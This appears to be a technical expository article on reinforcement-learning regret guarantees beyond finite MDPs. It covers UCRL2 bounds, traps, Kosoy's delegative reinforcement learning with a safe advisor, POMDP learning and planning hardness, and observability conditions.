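# Learning guarantees beyond finite Markov decision processes: partially observable and incomplete environment models

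## What a learning guarantee is, and why finite models fall short

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it does not know beforehand. A learning guarantee is a theorem about how well such an agent must do. A typical guarantee is that an agent running a particular algorithm, in any environment of a particular kind, will eventually earn almost as much reward per step as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The best understood guarantees are for finite Markov decision processes, where the environment has finitely many states and the agent always sees which one it is in.

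In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), proposed building a mathematical theory of alignment out of such guarantees. Her programme is called the learning-theoretic agenda. The real world is not a finite Markov decision process, so the agenda needs theorems that cover more general environments. One way to extend the finite theory is to give the environment a hidden state. Another is to leave part of the environment unspecified and ask the agent to do well whatever that part does.

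### Agents, environments and regret

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and every action the agent might take next. A policy is a rule that gives, for every history, the action to take or the probabilities with which to pick one. A learning algorithm is also a policy, because whatever the agent has learned is a function of its history.

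Comparing policies requires a rule for adding up rewards over time. The simplest rule is to sum the rewards over the first T steps, where T is the time horizon. The alternative is to use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the reward at step n the weight γⁿ. Multiplying the sum by 1−γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 before this scaling, so the effective horizon is about a hundred steps. An agent is called patient when its γ is close to 1.

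A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the current state, which the agent sees, and the agent's action. A finite MDP has a finite number of states, S, and actions, A. Given the current state, earlier events make no difference to what happens next, so some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing the environment. After T steps, it equals T·ρ* minus the reward the agent actually collected, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves. An agent that never learns loses some fixed amount per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only like √T, the average loss per step approaches zero. In the discounted version used in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), regret is the expected discounted reward of the best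 policy for the environment minus that of the agent's policy, and this difference must vanish as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

A guarantee also needs a hypothesis class, the set of models among which the agent must learn to act well. The class is learnable if a single algorithm has vanishing average regret on every member. A class with only one environment is trivially learnable, since the agent can run that environment's optimal policy from the first step. Learning gets hard when the same algorithm has to handle many environments that call for different behaviour.

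Bayesian regret is a weaker standard. It averages the regret over the class, weighted by a prior (a probability distribution over the hypotheses), so an algorithm can have low Bayesian regret and still fail badly on some unlikely member. With N equally likely hypotheses, no single regret can exceed N times the average, because none of the regrets is negative. Under either standard, the theorem covers only members of the class. Anyone who applies it to a real system must assume that the true environment is a member, an assumption learning theorists call realizability.

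### What the theory gives for finite MDPs

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result that later work uses for comparison. Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It uses these counts to build a confidence region, a set of MDPs that contains the true one with high probability. It then chooses optimistically, picking the MDP in the region with the highest achievable average reward and following that MDP's optimal policy. Either the optimism was justified and the agent earns high reward, or the agent gathers data about the actions it misjudged and the region shrinks. UCRL2 recomputes its policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

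The bound depends on how long it takes to undo a mistake. For any two states, consider the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter D of the MDP is the largest of these average travel times. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)),

where δ is the chance of failure that the user of the theorem will accept. The factors have a fairly simple origin. After n visits to a pair of state and action, the estimated probabilities of the S possible next states are off by roughly √(S/n) in total. Landing in a bad state costs at most about D, because the agent could have walked back in D steps. Adding up D·√(S/n) over all visits to all S·A pairs gives D·√S·√(S·A·T), which is D·S·√(A·T).

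The bound divided by T goes to zero as T grows, so the class of all MDPs with S states, A actions and a finite diameter is learnable. UCRL2 does not need D as an input, but how fast it learns depends on D, and no single number of steps is enough for every MDP in the class.

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20·log_A S, and T is at least D·S·A. Their proof uses an MDP made of about S/2 copies of a two-state MDP, in which one state gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1. Every action leads from the reward-0 state to the reward-1 state with the same small probability, except for one action in one copy, whose probability is slightly higher. The agent loses reward while it searches for that action among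 roughly S·A/4 candidates.

In the example below, a state is a list of yes/no facts about the world, so each further fact doubles the number of states. There are ten actions, the diameter is 200, δ = 0.05, and the target is an average regret of 0.01 per step. The third column follows from the upper bound of Jaksch and colleagues, and the fourth from their lower bound.

| Yes/no facts | States S | Steps that suffice for UCRL2 | Steps after which every algorithm still has expected average regret of 0.01 on some MDP |
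|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁹ |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 8.4 × 10³² | 4.8 × 10¹² |

At a billion steps a second, the figure for UCRL2 with twenty facts comes to about 21 billion years. For roughly the first 900,000 of those years, the bound is larger than T and so rules nothing out, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret can never exceed T. The gap between the two columns suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the algorithm or the proof rather than the problem, and later work supports this.

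That work replaces the diameter with the bias span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time, needs no advance knowledge of the span, and has regret of order √(span·S·A·T) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. But the bound takes this form only for very large T. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) puts the threshold at span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, which is 10⁷⁰ steps with ten states, ten actions and a span of ten. Its own algorithm, which also doesn't need to know the span, reaches the same rate after span²·S³·A steps, or a million in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The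 paper also proves that any algorithm that doesn't know the span must incur extra regret that grows with roughly the square of the span. Little room for improvement therefore remains for finite MDPs, and the factor S under the root cannot be removed.

A learning guarantee cannot simply replace the number of states with the length of the environment's shortest description. That length can be small even for a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, if its laws are simple, but a short description and a small diameter are not enough for fast learning, even when the agent can do no permanent damage. Kosoy gives a counterexample in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her update of the programme. The agent types binary digits into a terminal. If it enters the correct password of n digits, it earns reward for as long as it stays, and if it enters a wrong one, it starts over. The description is about n digits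 long, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 2n steps. But the agent can only find the password by trying, which takes some 550 billion attempts on average for n = 40.

### The two-button trap

All of these bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at the first step. In one environment, button A leads to reward 1 forever and button B to reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

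Let p be the probability that the agent's policy presses A. Since the agent has seen nothing yet, p is the same in both environments. If the maximum reward is scaled to 1, the policy earns p on average where A is the good button and 1−p where B is, so it loses 1−p in the first environment and p in the second. These losses add to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin loses exactly 1/2 in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. The argument does not depend on the discount factor or on the agent's memory or computing power. Waiting does not help either, if the agent sees nothing new and earns nothing while it waits.

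Each of these environments is an MDP with three states, so finiteness alone does not make a class learnable. The theorem about UCRL2 depends on the diameter also being finite. A trap is an irreversible transition after which good reward can no longer be reached. An MDP that contains a trap has infinite diameter, so the bound gives no guarantee. Enlarging a class never makes it easier to learn, so any class that contains both two-button environments is unlearnable, including the class of all environments that a computer program can simulate.

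However, whether a trap causes regret can depend on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good, there is one environment instead of two. The best policy for it earns 1/2 on average, and every policy that presses a button has zero regret. Nothing has changed from the agent's point of view, but the modeller now counts the uncertainty about the buttons as chance in the world rather than as the agent's ignorance.

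Kosoy describes two usual ways around the problem, neither of which suits surgery or operating a spacecraft. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes, with either a reset to the initial state after each one or a definition of regret that excludes mistakes from earlier episodes. Under that definition, an agent can enter a trap and still count as a good learner. Kosoy points out that on sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms of this kind end up entering every trap they encounter.

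Her own remedy is to let the agent hand the decision at any step to an advisor, who never enters a trap and who picks an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. The agent acts on its own only when every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the action is safe. For a finite set of N hypotheses, each a finite MDP together with an advisor, Kosoy proves that the regret shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4). The constants are large. If the theorem's one unspecified constant is set to 1, then with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and a typical recoverable mistake that loses ten steps' worth of reward, her bound falls below the trivial value of 1 only when the agent plans over more than about 500 million steps. Still, her guarantee holds in environments with traps, unlike UCRL2's. It also shows that the missing information has to come from someone who already knows what is dangerous.

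### What the agenda wants from such bounds

Kosoy argues for theorems in alignment because experiments can establish little by themselves. People may get only one attempt with a sufficiently capable system, and without a theory it is hard to tell whether a result from one algorithm or scale carries over to another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to cryptography, where a security proof reduces the problem to checking a list of assumptions, though it does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. A regret bound plays the same role in alignment. If the reward expresses what people want, the bound also limits how far the system can fall short of it. Finding such a reward is a separate, large problem on the same agenda.

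The bounds can also be used to define intelligence. The usual model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assigns prior probabilities to all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. AIXI is by definition optimal on average over that prior, but it may do badly in any particular environment, including the one people live in. Kosoy therefore asks for guarantees that hold in every environment in a class. She also observes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also design rockets, which hints that some guarantee of this broader sort applies to them.

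One objection is that the real world contains many traps, so perhaps an agent should simply have a good prior and do its best, with no guarantee for each environment. People may well avoid nuclear war this way, since nobody learns to avoid it by trial and error. But an agent whose prior gives real weight to the idea that raising its left arm is fatal will never raise it, and so will never find out that the idea is wrong. I don't think either consideration settles the dispute, but because traps exist, a supporter of regret bounds must at least say which environments the class leaves out and why the actual world is not one of them.

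### Why the true environment is not in the class

Even without traps, Kosoy had two reasons in 2018 to look beyond finite MDPs. The first is that the world has too many states. Nothing suggests that physical reality is a finite MDP of any size, and the table above shows what happens to the bounds at thirty yes/no facts. The second is that an agent sees only a small part of the world. Two situations that look the same to it can have different futures, so its observations are not states in the required sense. Uncertainty about the environment is enough to cause this problem. If an agent does not know which of two finite MDPs it is in, the overall process it faces has a hidden component, and it has to act on a belief state, a probability distribution over what it cannot see.

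The other reason is what Kosoy calls irreflexivity. To learn well, the agent must be able to compute, at least roughly, what to do under each hypothesis, so its hypotheses must be simpler than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent's own computer, other agents and human beings, and is more complex than any of them. AIXI has the same difficulty. It is uncomputable but all its hypotheses are computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside its hypothesis class.

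Every learning agent fails in some environment, which can be built from the agent's own algorithm. At every step, this environment runs the algorithm to compute which of two actions the agent is less likely to take next. It gives a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other. The agent then receives at most 1/2 per step on average, forever, while a policy that always takes the action this algorithm makes less likely would receive 1 at every step. The environment has no traps, since switching to this policy at any time would give full reward from then on. The environment is only slightly harder to compute than the agent, yet it lies outside any class on which the agent has vanishing regret.

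The same problem can arise between agents even when neither is malicious. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation finishes. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein offered a solution in which agents consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about agents with access to that same device. According to Kosoy's 2023 update, the solution works only if all the agents use the same oracle, so someone must have coordinated their design.

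A learning problem is nonrealizable when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. Learning theorists have a rich theory of this case for classification and sequence forecasting. They know much less about nonrealizable reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions change what it observes later, and an error in the model can lead the agent into regions where the model is even less accurate. Kosoy proposes using incomplete models as hypotheses. An incomplete model specifies some features of the environment and leaves the rest open, so a simple hypothesis can be true of a complicated environment.

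### The choices behind a guarantee

A guarantee outside the finite theory requires a choice of benchmark, and that choice can change whether an agent counts as having learned. Regret, as used so far, compares the agent with the best policy from the start. Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best that anyone could do from its current state. In the two-button trap, an agent that presses the wrong button has γ-regret of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, because nobody could do better from there. Its total γ-regret stays at 1 however long the run, so by this measure it has learned. When part of the environment is left unspecified, the benchmark becomes the most reward that the agent can secure however that part behaves.

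The model class must be large enough to contain a true description of the environment and small enough to learn. These demands conflict, so almost every theorem adds a restriction. For finite MDPs, the restriction is a finite diameter or a finite bias span. When states are hidden, a restriction must also address the fact that the agent can fail because its observations contain too little information about the current state. A restriction is useful only if someone could have reason to believe that a real environment satisfies it, so a weaker bound under a checkable condition may be more useful than a sharp bound under a condition that nobody can verify.

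Finally, learning can require too much computation. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues needs on the order of S³·A²·T operations over T steps, which counts as efficient because it is polynomial. But if the state consists of twenty yes/no facts and there are ten actions, the algorithm needs about 10²⁰ operations per step. Once traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it in polynomial time), including when there are only a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy first asks what an agent could learn from its data with unlimited computing power, then what it could learn in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and finally what it could learn when there are far too many hypotheses to list.

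## Adding hidden state: what partially observable models gain and what they cost

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model for an agent whose observations do not reveal the state. It is an MDP in which the agent sees only observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. A POMDP can describe situations that look the same but have different futures, as well as an agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. However, in the worst case the agent needs exponentially more data to learn, and even with a complete description of the environment, it may be unable to compute what to do.

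### Beliefs about a hidden state

A finite POMDP has finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, and three sets of probabilities. The initial probabilities give the chance of starting in each state. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The observation probability Z(o|s) is the chance of seeing o in state s. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) makes the reward depend on the observation and the action, so the agent always knows its reward. An MDP is the special case in which every observation identifies the state.

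An agent that knows these probabilities can compress its whole history into a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability that the current state is s given everything seen and done so far. Suppose it takes action a. Before it looks, the probability that the new state is s′ is the sum of P(s′|s,a)·b(s) over all the old states s. The agent then sees o, and Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a)·b(s) / Pr(o|b,a),

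where Pr(o|b,a), the total probability of seeing o, is the sum of the numerator over all s′. Nothing else about the past enters the formula, because once the current state is fixed, earlier events make no difference to the future.

For example, suppose a radio channel is either clear or busy and stays that way, and a sensor is right 80% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the channel is clear. After one "clear" reading, the belief is 0.8·0.5 / (0.8·0.5 + 0.2·0.5) = 0.8. After a second, it is 0.8·0.8 / (0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2), or about 0.94. A "busy" reading would then bring it back to 0.8, since each reading multiplies or divides the odds by four. If the channel can switch between readings with probability 0.1, the belief falls from 0.8 to 0.74 before the second "clear" reading and rises to about 0.92 after it.

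Memory helps here, unlike in any MDP whose state the agent sees. Suppose the agent must report once whether the channel is clear, the channel never switches, and taking readings carries no penalty. A policy that uses only the latest reading is right 80% of the time. A policy that waits until one answer has two more readings in its favor than the other is right 94% of the time and needs about three readings on average.

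### Turning a POMDP into an MDP

Any POMDP becomes an MDP if belief states replace the hidden states. The agent knows its own belief, so the state is now observable. The reward for an action is its expected reward under the belief. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the probability of each observation depends only on the current belief and the action. The belief process therefore has the Markov property, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the POMDP.

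However, the new MDP is almost never finite. In the channel example, after n more "clear" readings than "busy" ones, the belief is 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ+1), which is different for every whole number n. Two hidden states are therefore enough to produce infinitely many belief states, and a bound that grows with the number of states, such as UCRL2's, becomes infinite. Rounding beliefs to whole percentages makes their number finite, but ten hidden states still allow about 4.3 trillion of them.

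A more basic limitation of the reduction is that computing the belief requires P and Z, which the learner does not know. An agent in a finite MDP can see its state while it estimates the transitions, but an agent in an unknown POMDP cannot even compute its belief state. The reduction therefore works for planning with a known model, but it is not enough for a learning guarantee.

### Uncertainty about the model is also hidden state

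Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that a probabilistic mixture of finite MDPs is a finite POMDP but not, in general, a finite MDP. Suppose N MDPs have the same S states and the same actions, and chance picks one of them, number k, before the first step. This mixture is a POMDP with N·S hidden states. Each hidden state is a pair (k, s), where k never changes and s follows the transition probabilities of MDP number k. The agent observes only s.

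An example with the sensor numbers also proves the second half. Suppose two MDPs each have one action, pressing a button, and two states, a green light and a red light. Every press gives green with probability 0.8 in the first MDP and 0.2 in the second. An agent that finds them equally likely predicts green with probability 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one green light and about 0.76 after two. The prediction changes even though the light is green both times, so the light is not a Markov state. Adding any finite number of visible states does not help, because a finite MDP with one action can make only finitely many different predictions. The agent's prediction is 0.2 + 0.6·b, where b is the probability it assigns to the first MDP, and b can take infinitely many values.

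An agent with a prior over finitely many known MDPs therefore faces one known POMDP, and the best policy for its prior is the best policy for that POMDP. The two-button trap with a coin inside the environment is such a POMDP, and its hidden state is the result of the coin toss. So a theorist who starts with only a few finite MDPs needs POMDPs as soon as an agent in the model acts on its uncertainty.

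### Delegative reinforcement learning

Delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's method for avoiding traps, has this problem. When the agent delegates a decision to the advisor, it sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it takes only safe actions and takes an optimal one with probability above ε. Here a safe action is one that loses no value in the limit as γ approaches 1, and an optimal action is one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes the environment's transitions and the advisor's behaviour, and the advisor must be ε-sane under every hypothesis.

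The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples one hypothesis from its current belief and aims to follow that hypothesis's optimal policy until the interval ends. It counts an action as safe if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis not yet discarded, and it delegates to the advisor when the policy's action is not safe. After each step, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes safe actions for the rest of the interval and delegates when no action is safe.

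In the two-button trap, the agent delegates at the first step because each button is unsafe under one of the two hypotheses. An advisor who never takes an unsafe action must press the good button, so the agent learns all it needs by watching which button the advisor presses. The general proof extends this idea by having the agent delegate only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation gives it at least about η·ε of information on average. The agent starts with at most ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(η·ε). A lower threshold η means more delegations, while a higher one makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most about η·N.

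With the best choice of threshold, the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon. With the numbers from the earlier regret-bound example (ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1), an agent planning over 10¹⁴ steps has at least a 90% probability of delegating at most 36 million times, or about once every three million steps on average. The regret bound also rules out always delegating. If every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random counts as sane, and the regret of an agent that always copies this advisor never shrinks.

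The agent in this theorem is uncertain among N MDPs, so it already faces a POMDP. It avoids planning in that POMDP by acting as if one sampled MDP were the true one, and the proof shows that it loses little by doing so. The theorem has no similar way to handle the advisor's uncertainty. Nobody knows all the traps in the physical world, so Kosoy considers it more realistic to assume that the advisor avoids traps according to its own beliefs. But those beliefs are a mixture of possible worlds, and the theorem doesn't cover even a mixture of finite MDPs, because it allows only finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. A version for POMDPs would guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, which is weaker than the original guarantee but would still give the advisor every reason to build the agent.

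Kosoy's earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers general environments, with an advisor that knows both the environment and the reward and an agent that knows neither. It makes a much stronger assumption about the advisor, whose most likely action must always be optimal. Kosoy weakened this assumption in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, where the agent sees the reward directly. A human advisor who usually picks a decent action but only occasionally the best one, for instance, may well satisfy the weaker condition while failing the stronger one.

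The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, announced the 2019 paper in *New paper* (2019) and described two further results that the paper leaves out. The first is that, under certain assumptions, no one, including the advisor, can tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel. The second is a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone. The standard version excludes such cases because, if a disaster might strike at any moment, every delay loses long-run value, so a sane advisor would already have to respond to the danger as well as anyone could.

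Kosoy's 2018 programme lists several extensions besides POMDPs, including infinite sets of hypotheses and an advisor who does not have to be on call at every step. Another extension deals with state that is hidden from the advisor rather than from the agent. If the agent is halfway through building a reactor to a plan that exists only in its memory, an advisor who takes over may do something dangerous, even though the advisor is safe when working alone. Kosoy suggests a shared diary in which the advisor, and then the agent, records its reasoning, so that the plan becomes part of the visible environment.

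Kosoy also wants to allow an advisor who makes rare mistakes. The agent would stay statistically close to the advisor's policy so that its own mistakes remain rare too. But an agent still learning about its advisor has only a prediction of that policy, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that staying close to a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy does not reliably constrain an agent. This result does not refute Kosoy's proposal, because it measures closeness by KL divergence and Kosoy proposed Rényi divergence. Still, a proof that the proposal works would have to deal with errors in the prediction as well as errors by the advisor.

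### Why learning can take exponentially long

No algorithm can learn every finite POMDP quickly, even without traps. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove this with a hidden combination lock. Each episode lasts H steps, with A actions available at each step, and then the lock resets. The hidden state is either "good" or "bad". The agent starts in the good state and stays there as long as it takes the right action at each step. One wrong action puts it in the bad state until the episode ends. The agent observes only the step number. The only reward comes at the end, when the agent receives 1 with probability 1/2 + g if the whole sequence was right and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

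The agent's observations before the last step don't depend on whether it is on the right path. It learns only from the final reward, so each episode is equivalent to choosing one of M = Aᴴ action sequences and observing one noisy reward. With two actions and twenty steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, although the lock has only forty hidden states, two for each step.

If the right sequence always paid 1 and the others 0, the agent would have to try about half of the sequences on average. The noisy payoff makes the task harder, and the proof goes as follows. Imagine a dummy lock on which every sequence pays 1 with probability 1/2. Over T episodes, the agent tries the average sequence T/M times. Now replace the dummy with a lock on which sequence i is the right one. If nᵢ is the expected number of times the agent would try i on the dummy, then the replacement raises the probability that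 the agent ends up naming i by at most

½ · √(nᵢ · ln(1/(1−4g²))).

Few tries mean little evidence, and so little change in the agent's answer. The logarithm is at most 8g² when g is at most √(1/8), and the average of √nᵢ over all sequences is at most √(T/M). Averaged over all the locks, the agent's probability of naming the right sequence is therefore at most

1/M + ½ · √(8g²·T/M).

When T = M/(72g²), the second term is exactly 1/6. For the twenty-step lock with g = 0.1, this means that after 1.46 million episodes, any algorithm has at most a 17% chance of finding the combination, averaged over the possible combinations. For at least one combination, then, its chance is at most 17%. With forty steps, the same limit holds after 1.5 trillion episodes.

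If the agent could see whether it was in the good state, the problem would be easy. With two actions, each failed episode would reveal the right action for one step, so the agent would know the first nineteen actions after at most nineteen failures and have only two options left for the last. Hiding that one yes/no fact makes this tiny environment exponentially hard. Kosoy's password example is just as hard, but as an MDP with visible states it needs a huge number of them, because each state has to record the digits typed so far without showing whether they are right.

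The lock's best policy needs no memory because it chooses each action from the step number alone. The difficulty therefore does not come from the long memory that a POMDP can demand. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that learning stays exponential even if the agent only has to match the best memoryless policy. It also stays exponential if the agent is given a list of candidate value functions (rules that predict future reward from the history) that is certain to include the correct one. The transitions are also deterministic, so randomness in the hidden process does not explain the difficulty either. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) contains an even smaller version, with two hidden states, noiseless rewards and the same uninformative observation at every step but the last.

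Letting the agent see part of the state does not always help either. Shi and colleagues study states made up of several components, such as the conditions of different radio channels, where the agent can look up some of the components at each step but not all. They prove that some of these environments still require on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/g² episodes to find a policy within g of the best. Looking at different components over time may not reveal the full state. For example, suppose the state contains two random bits, redrawn at every step, that are equal if the agent is still on the right path and different if it is not. Each bit alone is a fair coin toss, so an agent that sees only one per step can't tell whether it is on the path. Combining bits from different steps doesn't help, because they belong to different pairs.

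These worst-case results depend on observations that carry no information about the hidden fact. A sensor that was right about the good state even 80% of the time would let a learner find the lock's combination quickly, so a theorem can exclude such locks by requiring observations to be informative enough.

### Why planning can be hard even with a known model

Planning means computing a good policy from a complete description of the environment. This is trivial for the lock because the description contains the combination. Planning is hard in other POMDPs, even though nothing is left to learn about them.

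With two possible observations between one action and the next, a plan for twenty actions must specify an action for each of 1,048,575 possible observation histories. A computer can search this tree one branch at a time, which takes little memory, but the time doubles with each additional step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. The paper also shows that planning takes only polynomial time in an ordinary MDP and is NP-complete in a POMDP without any observations, which places that case between the other two.

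Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited precomputation, there is probably no general way to carry out an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it runs.

Relaxing the goal does not remove the difficulty either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. This lowers the problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete, but there is still no known efficient algorithm for it. Even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

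Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that exact planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards count for little. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 is worth less than 1% of the maximum, so an agent can ignore it and plan over 459 steps. But the PSPACE result applies to finite-horizon problems like this one.

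The obstacles to learning and planning are independent of each other. With unlimited computing power, an agent could solve every finite-horizon planning problem, but it would still need just as many episodes to learn the lock. Conversely, a class that contains only one, fully known POMDP is trivial to learn, but computing the optimal policy may be infeasible. A theorem that bounds the number of episodes an agent needs may therefore assume a planning step that is too hard to compute. A fast planning algorithm, in turn, is of no use until the agent has a model.

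## Checking whether observations reveal enough to learn from

Several conditions exclude POMDPs whose observations reveal too little about the hidden state for fast learning, such as the combination lock. Most of these conditions test a numerical score calculated from the probabilities that link hidden states to observations. The score also appears in the learning bound, so a POMDP that barely passes the test is learnable in principle but still very slow to learn.

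### Scoring a sensor

The observation probabilities Z(o|s) form a matrix Z with a row for each observation and a column for each hidden state. If the agent's belief state is b, Zb lists the probabilities of its next observation. Two beliefs with the same Zb give the same probabilities for the next observation, even if they describe very different states.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, by Qinghua Liu, Alan Chung, Csaba Szepesvári and Chi Jin, uses the weakly revealing condition. With S hidden states, it requires the S-th largest singular value of Z to be at least some α > 0 at every step. In other words, ‖Zx‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every vector x with S entries, where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length. A closely related condition, γ-observability, appears in the work of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. It requires

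‖Zb − Zb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁

for all beliefs b and b′, where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

If a sensor reports which of two states holds and is right with probability ½ + ε, the rows of Z are (½+ε, ½−ε) and (½−ε, ½+ε). Multiplying Z by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 2ε·(1, −1). Z is symmetric, so its singular values are 1 and 2ε, and α = 2ε. Any two beliefs about two states differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which Z shrinks by a factor of 2ε, so γ = 2ε. For the radio sensor that is right 80% of the time, both tests give 0.6.

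As ε goes to 0, both scores go to 0 and the agent needs ever more data. To identify an unchanging state with 95% confidence by majority vote, it needs 7 readings from a sensor that is right 80% of the time, about 65 at 60%, and about 6,800 at 51%. The number of readings grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0 the readings carry no information about the state, so the hidden combination lock becomes possible again.

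It is not enough for every pair of states to give different readings, because the sensor may still confuse mixtures of states. Suppose a channel can be clear, half busy or busy, and the sensor reads "clear" with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 respectively. A channel that is equally likely to be clear or busy gives a "clear" reading half the time, and so does a half-busy channel. Z therefore sends the vector (½, −1, ½) to zero, and both scores are 0. Golowich and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time), planning stays hard if observations only have to separate individual states. When a score is zero, the vector that Z sends to zero identifies the mixtures that the sensor confuses.

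Both conditions leave the transition probabilities unrestricted. This helps in practice because an engineer can often add or improve sensors but can't change the environment's dynamics. However, the conditions exclude any environment with more hidden states than possible observations. They also exclude a robot whose camera goes dark in a tunnel, even if it works everywhere else, because Z must satisfy them at every step. A POMDP that fails these conditions may still be easy. For example, if the hidden state is a coin that affects nothing, the agent loses no reward by not knowing how it landed.

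### Looking several steps ahead

The multi-step version of the test uses m consecutive observations and the m−1 actions between them. Let M be a matrix with a column for each hidden state and a row for each possible combination of these actions and observations. Each entry is the probability of that row's observations if the agent starts in that column's state and takes that row's actions. The POMDP is m-step weakly revealing if the S-th largest singular value of M is at least α.

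Suppose a robot is at one of three positions in a corridor, and its only sensor detects the wall at the left end. With one observation, it can't tell the middle position from the right one. But if it moves one position left and looks again, it sees "wall, wall" from the left end, "open, wall" from the middle and "open, open" from the right. Calculating M for the two actions "left" and "right" gives α = 1, so the corridor passes the two-step test perfectly. It passes even though moving right doesn't help the robot tell the middle from the right, because the test needs only one informative sequence of actions.

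Mixtures of MDPs always fail the one-step test if the agent sees only the MDP's state, because they have more hidden states than observations. The earlier example with the green and red lights passes the two-step test with α = 0.6, because M then splits into two copies of the 80% sensor's matrix, one for each current light. If the MDPs differed only in a place ten steps away, m would have to be at least eleven.

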